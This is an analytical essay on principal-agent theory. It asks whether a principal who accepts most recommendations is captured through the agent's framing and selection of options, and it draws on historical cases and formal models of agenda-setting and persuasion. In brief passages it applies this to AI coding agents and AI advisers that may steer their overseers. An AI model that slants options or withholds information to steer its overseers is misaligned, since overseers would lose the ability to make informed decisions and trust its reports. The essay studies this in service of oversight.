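# Whether an agent's framing of options captures a principal who mostly accepts its recommendations

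## What it means when a principal accepts most recommendations

In most large organisations, one person prepares a decision and another makes it. Officials draft options for a minister, and managers bring proposals to a board. An engineer approves or rejects changes proposed by a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software largely on its own. Economists and political scientists call the party with the right to make the final decision the principal. The agent is the person, office or AI system that prepares the options and recommends one. According to The American Interest, the theory built on these terms starts from the worry that agents have interests of their own. Yet principals often approve most of what reaches them. The acceptance rate is the share of the agent's recommendations that the principal adopts. A high rate is hard to interpret because the agent who recommends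 an option has usually also chosen the alternatives.

Henry Kissinger, who ran the National Security Council staff under President Nixon, wrote in reflections printed in Time's *Special Section* that departments develop a policy they prefer and, when a president insists on options, typically place it between two absurd ones. A president who knew nothing could satisfy every department by "blindly choosing Option Two of any three choices submitted to him". His acceptance rate would be 100%, but the departments would have made the decisions.

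*The Irony of Vietnam* (Gelb and Betts, 1979) describes the same device in the American government's papers on the Vietnam War. A passage quoted in The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) recalls papers with "two patently unacceptable extremes of humiliating defeat and total war", and Option B between them. Option B was usually a gradual increase in troops or commitment, and over time these increases added up to an enormous one. Morton Halperin, who like Gelb had played a key role in the Pentagon's secret study of the war, warned in an interview for Time's *The Rules of the Game* against reading real beliefs into such memos. He said that an official writes to persuade his superior, and that often neither the writer nor the reader believed the arguments.

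In a hypothetical case, a transport minister must decide what to do with an old bridge, and her chief engineer sends her a paper that offers repair or replacement. Those two are the option set, meaning the alternatives that reach the principal, even though closing the bridge was also possible. Agenda-setting means deciding which questions and options reach her, in what order, and what happens if she refuses. The engineer sets the agenda when he leaves out closure, or when he brings up the bridge this month rather than after the budget. Framing means presenting the same options in a way that changes which one she chooses. The engineer has framed the choice if he lists the price of repair as £4 million a year for ten years and she would have chosen differently on reading "£40 million".

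What happens if a principal refuses a recommendation, known as the reversion point, can matter as much as the options themselves. Kissinger thought that President Eisenhower's formal procedures risked leaving the president to approve or reject a single recommended course, with no practical alternative if he rejected it. Nixon dreaded that position, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Kissinger in the White House*, and wanted recommendations from every agency. Kissinger and his staff then screened these for him. Under the plan that Nixon approved before his inauguration, The New York Review of Books reports, Kissinger was to define the alternatives and control the process from beginning to end. Nixon thus relied on Kissinger, rather than the departments, to set his options.

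### Four explanations of a high acceptance rate

Some writers thought the loaded papers on Vietnam misled the presidents who approved them. In a chapter reprinted in *Vietnam and America*, Gelb and Betts list this among the rival explanations of the war: officials deceived their superiors and built the alternatives to limit their choices. Gelb and Betts themselves concluded, in Fareed Zakaria's summary in the foreword to their book, that policymakers considered all the options, heard the dissenters and knew the policy they were adopting had little chance of success. If that is right, the presidents picked the middle option because they wanted a middle option, and the false extremes around it made little difference. The papers and the approvals would look the same whether the presidents were misled or got the option they wanted.

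A principal can end up accepting most recommendations for at least four reasons. The simplest is that the agent shares her aims and recommends what she would have picked anyway. According to The American Interest, the political scientist John DiIulio argued in 1994 that many high-functioning organisations owe their performance more to norms and social habits than to economic incentives. He called the people who work in them "principled agents". A principal can also create this alignment by appointing people who think as she does.

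She may instead accept because she knows that the agent is better informed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this case. A poorly informed principal does best to rubber-stamp the agent's proposal, because she might pick something worse herself, provided that the agent's objectives are not too far from her own. She keeps the formal right to decide, but the agent has real authority, meaning effective control over what gets decided. Gelb similarly told Time that everyone in Washington got a slice of Vietnam policy because the man handling a piece of it "is thought to know best".

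Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, drew attention in the 1930s to influence that runs in the opposite direction, from the principal to the agent. Under his rule of anticipated reactions, a subordinate works out what the superior would refuse and never proposes it. The superior may never have to say no, so an observer who looks only for refusals will miss her power. The acceptance rate also leaves out ideas that were never submitted. If an official has 150 ideas, submits the 100 that look safe and gets 90 of them approved, the acceptance rate is 90%, though the minister has in effect approved 60% of what the official wanted.

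Because agents anticipate how the principal will respond, their recommendations are also a poor guide to what they think. According to Halperin, George Ball, the senior State Department official who argued against the war, endorsed one of the proposals to begin bombing because he thought no one would listen to him further if he rejected it outright. Anticipation can even lower the acceptance rate. The National Interest repeats a former White House official's complaint that planners who believe a mission needs 50,000 troops ask for 100,000 because they expect the White House to halve every number. The halved request then counts as a refusal, although the planners got the force they wanted.

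The remaining explanation is that the agent steers the decision toward its own preference by choosing and framing the options. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, asked for 40,000 more troops. He presented that request between a smaller option of 10,000 to 11,000, mostly to train Afghan forces, and a larger one of 85,000. President Obama sent 30,000 and ordered them to begin withdrawing after 18 months. The smaller and larger options may or may not have influenced him. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, had used the same layout earlier that year, and the journalist Bob Woodward wrote that everyone "recognized this for the stunt it was". A principal who recognizes the tactic can correct for it, but we can't tell whether Obama corrected enough without knowing what he would have ordered if 40,000 had been the largest option.

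### The steering effect

An artificial example illustrates that missing comparison. A principal faces 100 choices, each between an option A and an option B. Her agent leans toward A and recommends it every time, and she accepts 90 of the recommendations, so she picks A 90 times. If she faced the same choices with an agent who leaned toward B and recommended it every time, she might also accept 90 of those recommendations. She would then pick A only 10 times. The steering effect, which is the change in how often the principal picks an option when the agent favours it instead of its rival, would be 80 percentage points.

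Or she might still have picked A 90 times. The second agent's acceptance rate would then be 10%, and the steering effect would be zero.

The first agent's 90% acceptance rate fits both outcomes. In some of the 100 choices, the principal would pick A whatever the agent recommends, in some she would pick B regardless, and in the rest she follows the agent. With the A-leaning agent, the 90 choices of A include both those where she would pick A anyway and those where she follows. When the agent favors B instead, only the choices where she follows switch, so the steering effect equals their share of all choices. If p and q are the acceptance rates under the two agents, the effect is p + q − 1. When p is 0.9 and q is unknown, the effect can be anywhere from −10 to 90 percentage points. A negative effect means the principal reacts against advice.

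Nobody outside a laboratory makes the same 100 choices twice, so experimenters randomly assign comparable people to agents with opposite leanings. A 2026 experiment did much the same with analysts, using an AI agent as the adviser.

The test divides the four explanations into two pairs. If the agent shared the principal's aims, replacing it with an opponent should change little, because she already had her own reasons for her choices. The effect should also be small if the agent had been holding back options she would refuse, because she will refuse them when a bolder replacement proposes them. Knowing deference and steering both produce a large effect, so the size of the effect alone can't distinguish them.

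### When influence amounts to capture

Suppose a health minister has decided to follow her chief medical officer on vaccine schedules because he reads the trials and she does not. If he were replaced by someone equally qualified who leans the other way on close calls, her decisions on those calls would change too. The steering effect could easily reach 80 points. Few people would call her captured. She has delegated, in the sense that she knowingly lets him decide and would endorse that arrangement if she learned how he chooses.

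The second half of that definition matters if, for example, the officer's leaning comes from consulting work for a manufacturer. The minister still trusts him and signs as many of his recommendations as before, and the steering effect is still 80 points. But she agreed to follow a man who weighs the evidence, and she would withdraw her agreement if she learned how he actually chooses.

A principal is captured when the agent's own leaning moves her decisions away from what she would choose if well informed, and she hasn't agreed to this. A steering effect is evidence only that the agent influences her. Measuring the divergence also requires an estimate of what she would choose if well informed. In the example of 100 choices, suppose she would pick A 70 times with full information and time to think. Under the A-leaning agent she picks it 90 times, so at least 20 decisions differ from her informed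 choice. Under the B-leaning agent she picks it 10 times, so at least 60 do. The steering effect is 80 points whichever agent she uses, but the minimum number of changed decisions is three times as high with the B-leaning one.

Consent is the hardest of the three to establish. The direct test is to tell the principal how the agent chooses and ask whether she wants to continue. Some cases remain difficult even then. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal with too many activities under her authority, who has no time to learn about each and so "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". She seems to have accepted the errors along with the workload if she took on those activities knowing this would happen and would do so again, but not if she believed all along that she was reviewing the projects properly.

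Scholars of regulation have dealt with this kind of inference for longer. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that their colleagues diagnosed capture too readily, often with little more evidence than that a rule suited the industry. By their definition, regulation is captured when the regulated industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests. To prove capture, an investigator must propose a model of the public interest that others can contest, show that policy shifted away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused the shift.

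A high acceptance rate, much like a rule that suits the industry, is a reason to look further. The rest of the standard for showing regulatory capture carries over with two changes. First, the principal's own informed choice replaces the public interest as the benchmark. This is easier to establish, because an investigator can give a minister the full file and ask her what she would choose, whereas people disagree about what the public interest is. Second, the investigator doesn't have to show intent, because an official may slant a paper out of habit, and an AI system may favour one kind of option because of its training, without anyone having meant it to. The investigator must instead show that the principal had not agreed to the slant.

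### Matters that never reach the principal

Both agents in the 100-choice example offered A and B. If there was also an option C that neither agent mentioned, comparing the two agents will not reveal it. The principal might therefore miss the option she would have liked best even if the steering effect is zero.

Political scientists argued about this gap in the 1960s. Robert Dahl and others had studied power in American cities by asking who got their way in actual decisions. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that this overlooked a second face of power, which they called nondecision-making. People exercise it by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures to confine decisions to safe issues. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear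 looking disloyal, expect to be alone, or assume that the matter would be sent to a committee and never acted on. The minutes would record no disagreement. His silence is also an example of Friedrich's anticipated reactions, except that it removes the whole question rather than just an unwelcome answer to it.

The obvious objection is that things that do not happen are hard to observe and endless in number. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) argued that Bachrach and Baratz had confused covert control by particular people with the general "mobilization of bias", which *Nondecision Making* defines as the prevailing beliefs and procedures that privilege some groups over others. He thought their approach did not help empirical research and encouraged a concern with the minutiae of political action. Bachrach and Baratz answered him the same year in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*.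 Debnam's distinction is useful for the case of the minister and her bridge. An engineer who deletes closure from the paper has exercised covert control, and earlier drafts may prove it. If nobody in the department has ever thought of closing a bridge, no earlier draft will mention the option.

Comparing similar cases can recover part of what the minutes leave out. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. Crenson traced much of the delay to Gary's dominant employer, U.S. Steel. The reaction people expected from the company was enough to discourage discussion, without the company having to do much. This comparison resembles the test with two agents, with cities in place of runs, but it is weaker because the cities differ in more than their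 employers.

Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974) uses Crenson's cities to argue for a third face of power, the shaping of what people want. On his account, the most effective power prevents grievances from forming. Applied to a principal, this idea challenges the conditions for capture. Ten years of briefings from one department may have taught a minister to want what the department wants. She would then make the same choice with the full file in front of her and cheerfully consent to the way her officials choose, so there would be neither divergence nor lack of consent.

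Critics replied that anyone who calls such a person dominated is claiming to know her real interests better than she does. Lukes answered that we can look at what people choose when they have more independence, for instance when control over them loosens. For a minister, this might mean comparing her decisions with what she said before she took office or after she moved to another department, though any difference could also mean that she learned something in between. Kissinger thought that most high officials leave office with the perceptions they brought to it, but this is only one man's impression.

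## Formal models in which the agent chooses the options

In a formal model, a theorist can assume what the principal wants and calculate how far an agent moves her away from it. In the models below, the agent influences her mainly through which options he proposes and which he withholds. Persuasion models, in which he shapes her beliefs about the options, are a separate family.

### A single proposal

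Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a town that votes on its budget. An official, the "setter", proposes one figure, which the voters can only approve or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a reversion point set by law, such as zero or last year's budget. The setter knows what the voters want and tries to get the largest budget they will pass. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more spending on schools is good for the community.

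Suppose one voter, standing in for the majority, wants a budget of 50 and minds a budget of 60 exactly as much as one of 40. She then approves any proposal at least as close to 50 as the reversion point is. If the reversion point is 20, she accepts anything up to 80, but if it is 45, she accepts only up to 55. In general, if the reversion point r is below 50, the most she will accept is 50 + (50 − r), or 100 − r. The setter works out this limit and proposes exactly that amount.

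She approves his proposal every time, so the acceptance rate is 100% whether he overshoots her ideal by 30 or by 5. If he were replaced by a setter who wanted the smallest possible budget, the new setter would propose nothing and spending would stay at the reversion point. The replacement would therefore lower the budget by 60 when the reversion point is 20, and by 10 when it is 45.

The voter who approves 80 has made no mistake, and nobody has misled her. She finds 80 as good as 20, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. If an investigator gave her all the facts and asked her to choose again between 80 and 20, he would have no reason to think anything had gone wrong. To discover that she ends up 30 away from what she wants, he would have to ask what she would have proposed herself.

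The symmetry in this example simplifies the arithmetic, but the result doesn't depend on it. Romer and Rosenthal assumed only that each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes other levels less the further they lie from it on either side. If the reversion point is below the median voter's favourite, lowering it further never reduces the budget the setter can get approved, and usually increases that budget. If the reversion point is at or above the median favourite, no larger budget can win a majority, so the setter accepts the reversion point.

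They also found that most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". If he needs approval for all spending, refusal means no service at all, so the voter in the example will accept anything up to 100. If he may spend 40 without a vote, refusal is less bad for her and she accepts no more than 60. She has given up a formal power but ends up 10 away from her ideal rather than 50. Similarly, a minister who must approve a department's whole programme or see it lapse would be in a stronger bargaining position if the programme continued at last year's level when she refused. School budget votes in Oregon, where a statutory formula fixes the reversion point, offered a way to test the prediction.

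The setter in this model never loses a vote, because he knows exactly what will pass. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (1990) acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". He and Romer had already relaxed one assumption in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979), where the setter is unsure who will vote. A small change to the example shows how uncertainty can lower the acceptance rate. Suppose the reversion point is 20 and the setter does not know whether the voter's ideal is 50 or 40. He can ask for 60, which she will accept in either case, or ask for 80, which she will reject if her ideal is 40, leaving him with 20.

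If the setter thinks the voter's two possible ideals are equally likely, asking for 80 yields 50 on average, so he asks for 60 and always wins. If he is 80% sure that her ideal is 50, asking for 80 yields 68 on average, so he asks for 80 and, if his estimate is right, loses one vote in five. The setter with an 80% acceptance rate therefore gets more on average than the one with a 100% rate. Rejections in this example come from the setter's uncertainty about the voter, and they are a poor measure of her control over him.

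### Approval without checking

Romer and Rosenthal's voter knows what each budget is worth to her, but a board often does not know what an investment plan is worth. Aghion and Tirole study this situation, distinguishing the formal right to decide from real authority. In their model, neither the principal nor the agent knows at first which projects are good, and each can put in effort to improve the chance of finding out. If the principal finds out, she picks her favourite project, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent finds out, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it.

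Write c for the chance that she becomes informed, a for the chance that he does, and B for the value to her of her favourite project. His favourite is worth sB to her on average, where s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

c × B + (1 − c) × a × s × B.

The first term comes from the cases in which she has real authority, and the second from those in which he has it.

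In a simplified example, a principal checks 20% of proposals, rejects the checked ones that do not suit her, and approves all the others. If 90% of both the checked and unchecked proposals suit her, she rejects 2% of the total and approves 98%, including 8% that she would have refused if she had checked them. If only 60% suit her, her acceptance rate falls to 92%, while the unsuitable proposals she approves rise to 32% of all proposals.

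| Share she checks | Share that suit her | Acceptance rate | Unsuitable approvals, as a share of all proposals | Rejections among checked proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% | 8% | 10% |
| 20% | 60% | 92% | 32% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 2% | 10% |

The last two rows have the same acceptance rate, but the principal in the last row checks four times as many proposals and lets through far fewer bad ones. The acceptance rate depends on both how often she checks proposals and how often she rejects the ones she checks. The rejection rate among checked proposals is the informative figure because it estimates the share of unsuitable proposals among those she didn't check.

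That estimate depends on how she picks the cases. If she checks the proposals that look suspicious, she will overestimate the problem. If she checks everything above £1 million and the agent knows this, he can follow her preferences above that amount and his own below it, and she will underestimate the problem. She also needs a fair number of checks, because two rejections in 20 random checks are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%.

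Whether she should approve the proposals she hasn't read depends on how much she stands to gain or lose. Let s be the share of proposals that are suitable, G her average gain from a suitable one, and L her average loss from an unsuitable one, with gains and losses measured from what happens if she refuses (the reversion point). She should approve unread proposals when s × G is greater than (1 − s) × L. If 90% are suitable, she should approve unless her average loss is more than nine times her average gain. If 60% are suitable, the limit falls to one and a half times her average gain. A principal who faces a worse outcome on refusal therefore has reason to approve more, even if the agent's proposals are no better.

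Aghion and Tirole built their model so that this condition always holds. The agent's favourite project may bring the principal nothing, but it never leaves her worse off than having no project. They note that if one of the serious candidates would cost her money and the agent can prove which one it is, she should refuse to approve anything until he has shown that his proposal isn't that one. Her formal authority is still of some use in that case, because it lets her extract information.

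Checking more is not always better for the principal. The agent gets his favourite option only when she is uninformed, so the more she checks, the less he gains from investigating and the less effort he makes. Overload means she checks less, which gives the agent more initiative, and Aghion and Tirole found that it may leave her better or worse off on balance.

The agent may also have a reason to keep the principal overloaded. Suppose he holds information that would make her own investigation easier. If she becomes informed, she will choose her favourite project, whatever it is worth to him. He therefore withholds the information if he thinks he would do better by getting his own way. By contrast, an agent with the formal right to decide always gains in the model when the principal is better informed, because she can advise him but can't overrule him.

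### When the principal sees only what the agent proposes

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed principal knows the value of every candidate project. In practice, a principal usually checks only the one proposed. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) starts from this case. The principal can verify everything about the project the agent selects, but she does not know what else he could have selected. Before he looks at his options, she announces which kinds of project she will permit. He then picks the permitted project he likes best.

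The idea came from merger policy. A competition authority may want to maximise total welfare, meaning profits plus benefits to consumers. If it allows every merger that increases total welfare, a firm with several possible mergers will propose the most profitable one. If it instead blocks any merger that harms consumers, the firm may have to propose another that is less profitable but increases total welfare more. The stricter rule can therefore serve the authority's aim better than a rule that simply restates it. But if the firm's only possible merger would increase total welfare while harming consumers, the stricter rule blocks it and the gain is lost.

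*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, a note inspired by their work, gives a numerical example. Project A is worth 9 to the agent and 10 to the principal, and is always available. Project B is worth 7 to the agent and 100 to the principal, but is available only 70% of the time. Only the agent knows whether B is available. He can hide a project, but he can't misdescribe one he reveals. If they don't agree on a project, both get zero.

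A principal who approves anything better than nothing will receive A every time, because the agent prefers 9 to 7. She accepts every proposal and earns 10. If she announces that she will never accept A, the agent proposes B when he has it and otherwise stays silent. She still accepts every proposal she receives, but she earns 70 on average. The only sign of her stricter rule is that she receives no proposal 30% of the time.

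She can do slightly better still by approving A at random, with a probability just under 7/9. Proposing A is then worth just under 7 to the agent, so he still proposes B whenever he can. When he can't, she now gets some value from A. She earns about 72 on average, and her acceptance rate drops to about 93%.

In this example, a principal who carefully compares every proposal with doing nothing will find A worth accepting. She will reject none of the proposals she checks and still miss B every time. To notice, she would have to find out which options the agent considered and left out. Refusing A also takes some resolve, because she gains 10 by accepting it once it is proposed, and the agent will propose it if he expects her to accept.

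For the general case, Armstrong and Vickers proved that the best rule sets a minimum benefit to the principal, which can vary with how much the agent gains from the project. If the set of available projects is fixed, the principal should forbid some that would benefit her, in the hope of getting a better one. On this analysis, a chief executive who approves every investment expected to return more than the cost of capital is usually too lenient. If the agent has to search for projects, the principal may also want to allow a few that harm her, to make searching worthwhile for him. In the published version, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) also considered paying the agent to choose a desirable project.

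Armstrong and Vickers's theory assumes that the agent does not react badly to restrictions. They cite a 2006 experiment by Falk and Kosfeld in which people lost motivation when a principal restricted their choices, and say that their model leaves out this effect.

### Approval as a deliberate rule

Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, showed that a principal may have good reasons to approve requests she knows are inflated, even though doing so makes her look captured. In their model, a principal decides the size of one investment in each period, and the right size depends on business conditions that only the current agent observes. Every agent wants to invest more than she does, by the same known amount. She cannot sign away her right to overrule him. But if she cuts each request down to what she wants, later agents will stop giving her precise figures.

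Suppose that the right size for an investment is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that agents want 0.1 more, and that the principal's loss is the square of the difference between the actual size and the right one. If she ignores the agents and always invests 0.5, she loses 0.083 per period on average. If she listens to them but always chooses the size she prefers, the most they will reveal is whether the right size is above or below 0.3, and she loses about 0.031. If she approves every request in full, each request is exactly 0.1 too high and she loses 0.01. She has an incentive to keep approving every request as long as she values next period's results at least a third as much as this period's.

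Even so, the principal can improve on full approval, because agents sometimes ask for more than 1, which is too much for her under any conditions. Alonso and Matouschek proved that unlimited approval is never the best rule in their model, because a principal who can keep that promise could also keep a promise to approve requests up to some limit. In this example the best limit is 0.9, which reduces her loss to about 0.0087. The more the agents' wishes differ from hers, the lower the limit should be. When the agents' bias is small, a rule of this kind is best for almost all common patterns of business conditions. This fits the practice of many firms, which let managers decide on small investments and refer large ones to senior management.

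An agent who wants 1.05 and knows the principal's limit will ask for 0.9 and get it. The principal therefore accepts every request whether or not she has a limit, so a record without refusals doesn't prove that she has none. An investigator could ask her how inflated the requests are and where she would stop, both of which she knows in the model. A real principal who answers both questions correctly has probably delegated. If she is surprised to hear that the requests are inflated at all, there is reason to suspect capture.

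A principal who cares less about the future can't credibly promise to approve whatever agents ask for, even up to a limit, so her best policy is to offer a short menu of her own. Alonso and Matouschek's example is a dean who lets a department make either two junior job offers or one senior offer, but won't let it make three junior offers when the junior candidates turn out to be strong. Because the dean chose the options, the department's choice between them is weak evidence of who controls hiring.

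Alonso and Matouschek close with the reverse case, in which the adviser stays while his principals change, as when British civil servants serve successive governments. In an informal extension of their model, they argue that such an official does best to report conditions truthfully and let each government do what it likes, even if he disagrees with its policies, provided he cares enough about how future governments will treat his advice. Ministers would accept his advice because it was accurate.

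### Proposals in sequence

The agents so far have made one proposal for each decision, but a committee chair can often make another after each vote. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a chair can lead members through a series of votes to any outcome he likes if they vote on each proposal as though it were the last and majority preferences form a cycle, as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Later work suggested that members who think ahead are much safer, at least if the chair must fix his list of proposals in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, let the chair choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, and found that thinking ahead no longer protects members.

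Their introductory example has four policies, w, x, y and z. The chair likes w best, then x, then y, then z. Three members vote. From best to worst, the first ranks the policies z, w, x, y; the second ranks them x, y, z, w; and the third ranks them y, z, w, x. A majority therefore prefers w to x, x to y, y to z, and z to w. The initial default is z. In each of three rounds, the chair makes a proposal, which becomes the new default if it passes. The default after the last round takes effect.

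The chair proposes y, then x, then w. Everyone can predict that in the last round he will propose the policy he likes best among those that can beat the current default. Working backwards from that round shows what is really at stake in each vote.

| Round | Default | Proposal | Final outcome if members approve | Final outcome if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | y | w | x |
| 2 | y | x | w | x |
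| 3 | x | w | w | x |

In every round the members are in effect choosing between w and x. The first and third members prefer w, so they vote yes each time, and the chair gets w, his favourite policy, with every proposal accepted. All three members would rather have kept z. The first member likes z best, but in round 1 he votes to replace it with y, the policy he likes least, because he correctly expects that a refusal would lead to x.

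Ali and colleagues proved that the chair can get his favourite policy from any starting point, given enough rounds, exactly when the problem is "manipulable". This means that for every policy other than his favourite, there is another policy that he and a majority both strictly prefer. If the list of policies is finite and no one's ranking has ties, the number of rounds he needs is at most one less than the number of policies. If the choices are continuous, he can get as close to his favourite as he likes, assuming members break ties consistently.

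This condition, manipulability, almost always holds when policies vary along three or more dimensions and each person prefers policies closer to his or her own ideal, even if the members largely agree with one another and the chair is the outlier. It also holds whenever the group is dividing money, because the chair can take from one member and offer a little to everyone else. A chair who faces an awkward vote on a single question can therefore gain by bundling it with other matters, including ones already settled to his satisfaction.

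Manipulability fails when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking, unless the policy at the top of that ranking is also the chair's favourite. The standard case is a single dimension, such as the size of a budget. The chair can then get stuck at any level between the median member's ideal and his own, because a majority will refuse to move closer to his ideal. With two dimensions, manipulability fails if the chair's ideal lies outside the area spanned by the members' ideals. The general results for dividing money also assume that no member has a veto.

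The chair also needs a deadline. If he can always make another proposal, he can't promise to stop. In the example with unlimited rounds, members would let him replace z with y but then refuse x, because they'd expect him to move from x to w, and a majority prefers y to w. Ali and colleagues conclude that a chair without a natural deadline has an incentive to create one, for instance by declaring a crisis.

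These results concern groups, and a board or cabinet may well meet their conditions. A lone minister with consistent preferences does not, because nothing passes without her consent and the agent has no other voters with whom to build a majority against her. Once he has moved her from a reversion point of 20 to a budget of 80, she will like any budget he prefers to 80 less than she likes 80. Extra rounds therefore gain him nothing beyond what Romer and Rosenthal's setter gets with a single proposal.

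## Formal models in which the agent shapes what the principal believes

An agent who can't change the options can still influence the principal's choice by controlling what she learns about them. In most of the models below, the principal is unsure what her options are worth and depends at least partly on the agent to find out.

### Choosing what to investigate

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor, the agent, and a judge, the principal. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

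If the prosecutor's investigation reveals nothing, the judge always acquits. If it always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He gets more convictions with an investigation that always implicates a guilty defendant and implicates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, this implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that an implicated defendant is as likely to be innocent as guilty, so she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. She convicts 60 people and acquits the other 40, all of them innocent. If the investigation implicated 31 innocent people, most of the implicated would be innocent, and she would acquit them all.

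The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she correctly infers from each report how likely the defendant is to be guilty. But she reaches the right verdict in only 70 of the 100 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. With the full facts, she would have got all 100 right.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that a sender can always get his best result by making recommendations that the receiver always follows. The prosecutor's acceptance rate is therefore 100%, counting the 40 cases in which he in effect recommends acquittal. A replacement who wanted acquittals would find out nothing, and the judge would follow him every time too. The conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero, a steering effect of 60 percentage points. (The formula p + q − 1 doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each agent recommends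 his favourite every time.)

The prosecutor's 40 recommendations against his own interest make the other 60 persuasive. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* describes how a prosecutor who does not push for conviction when a defendant is clearly innocent gives the judge a reason to trust him in other cases. An adviser's record of such concessions is therefore weak evidence that he is impartial.

If the truth comes out later, an investigator can use a better test, which is to compare the error rate among decisions the agent wanted with the error rate among those it didn't. In the judge example, half of the convictions turn out to be wrong, but none of the acquittals do. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that, in general, when the sender has designed the information to suit himself, the receiver takes the action the sender likes least only if she is certain that it is right.

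An observer can learn little from a record of decisions without later outcomes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) starts from a prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. The share of defendants who are guilty could be 20%, if every convicted defendant was as likely innocent as guilty and every acquitted one was certainly innocent, or 70%, if every convicted defendant was certainly guilty and every acquitted one was as likely innocent as guilty.

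The judge could protect herself by committing to a stricter standard of proof, such as convicting only when guilt is at least 90% likely. The prosecutor would then do best with an investigation that implicates the 30 guilty defendants and about 3 innocent ones, and the judge would get about 97 verdicts right instead of 70. As with the stricter rule in Armstrong and Vickers's model, this works only if the prosecutor believes that she would acquit someone who is 80% likely to be guilty.

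The prosecutor's own commitment matters just as much. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) points out that if he can say whatever he likes about a case, the judge ignores him and always acquits. The 60% result is therefore a better fit for an official who must publish the studies he commissions than for one who briefs his minister in private.

### Recommending what the principal will accept

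The prosecutor wants the same verdict whatever the facts are. The agent in *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shares the principal's preferences between projects but sometimes recommends the worse one.

In their example, project one is worth either 1 or 7 to both the agent and the principal, and project two is worth either 4 or 6. Each value is equally likely. Only the agent knows the true values, and he can't prove them. The principal can also refuse both projects. Refusal is worth nothing to him, but suppose it is worth 5.2 to her.

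An honest agent would recommend project one when it is worth 7, and project two otherwise. The principal would accept project one but refuse project two, because project two is worth only 5 on average when he recommends it. The agent would then have a reason to recommend project one even when it is worth 1, since he prefers 1 to nothing.

The agent and the principal can settle into a compromise. When project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 4, the agent recommends project one a third of the time. Because he leaves out some of these weaker cases, project two is worth exactly 5.2 on average when he does recommend it. The principal always accepts project one but accepts project two only a quarter of the time, which makes the agent indifferent between a certain 1 and a one-in-four chance of 4.

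Che and colleagues call this pandering. The agent has no special liking for project one, but he recommends it more often than he thinks it deserves because the principal can refuse the alternative. An observer who saw her accept project one every time might mistakenly conclude that the agent was steering her toward it. Pandering is a version of Friedrich's anticipated reactions in which the agent changes his advice rather than just withholding it.

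Pandering leaves both the principal and the agent worse off. The principal gets 5.75 on average, but she would get 6 if she let the agent decide. Che and colleagues found that full delegation beats advice whenever the advice involves pandering. A better payoff from refusing can also hurt her. If refusal were worth slightly less than 5 to her, she would accept every honest recommendation and get 6 on average. In the setter model a better reversion point strengthens the voter's position, but here it gives the agent a reason to mislead. If refusal is worth more than 5.5 to her, the agent can't persuade her of anything.

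It can also be hard to guess which project will benefit. Project two looks better at first because it is worth 5 on average, while project one is worth 4. Project one looks better only after the agent says it beats project two, because it must then be worth 7.

The overall acceptance rate in this example is about 69%, which hides the difference between 100% for one project and 25% for the other. Breaking the rate down by type of proposal shows the difference but not the reason for it. To find the reason, an investigator needs the agent's own ranking, perhaps from working papers. An agent who panders makes recommendations that depart from his ranking toward what the principal usually accepts, while one who steers makes recommendations that follow his ranking and depart from hers.

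### When a different opinion helps

Most of the models so far treat disagreement between principal and agent as bad for the principal. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) finds that some disagreement can help her if the agent still has to do the research. In its example, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies, L and R. The right policy is worth 1 to each of them and the wrong one is worth 0. The president is 70% sure that R is right.

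Suppose the minister can learn the truth by investigating, which lowers his own payoff by 0.4. If he shares the president's view, he expects 0.7 from choosing R at once and 0.6 from investigating, so he doesn't investigate. A minister who thinks the two policies equally likely to be right expects 0.5 from guessing and 0.6 from investigating, so he investigates and finds the right policy. Investigating doesn't lower the president's payoff, so the president expects 1 from the second minister and only 0.7 from the first.

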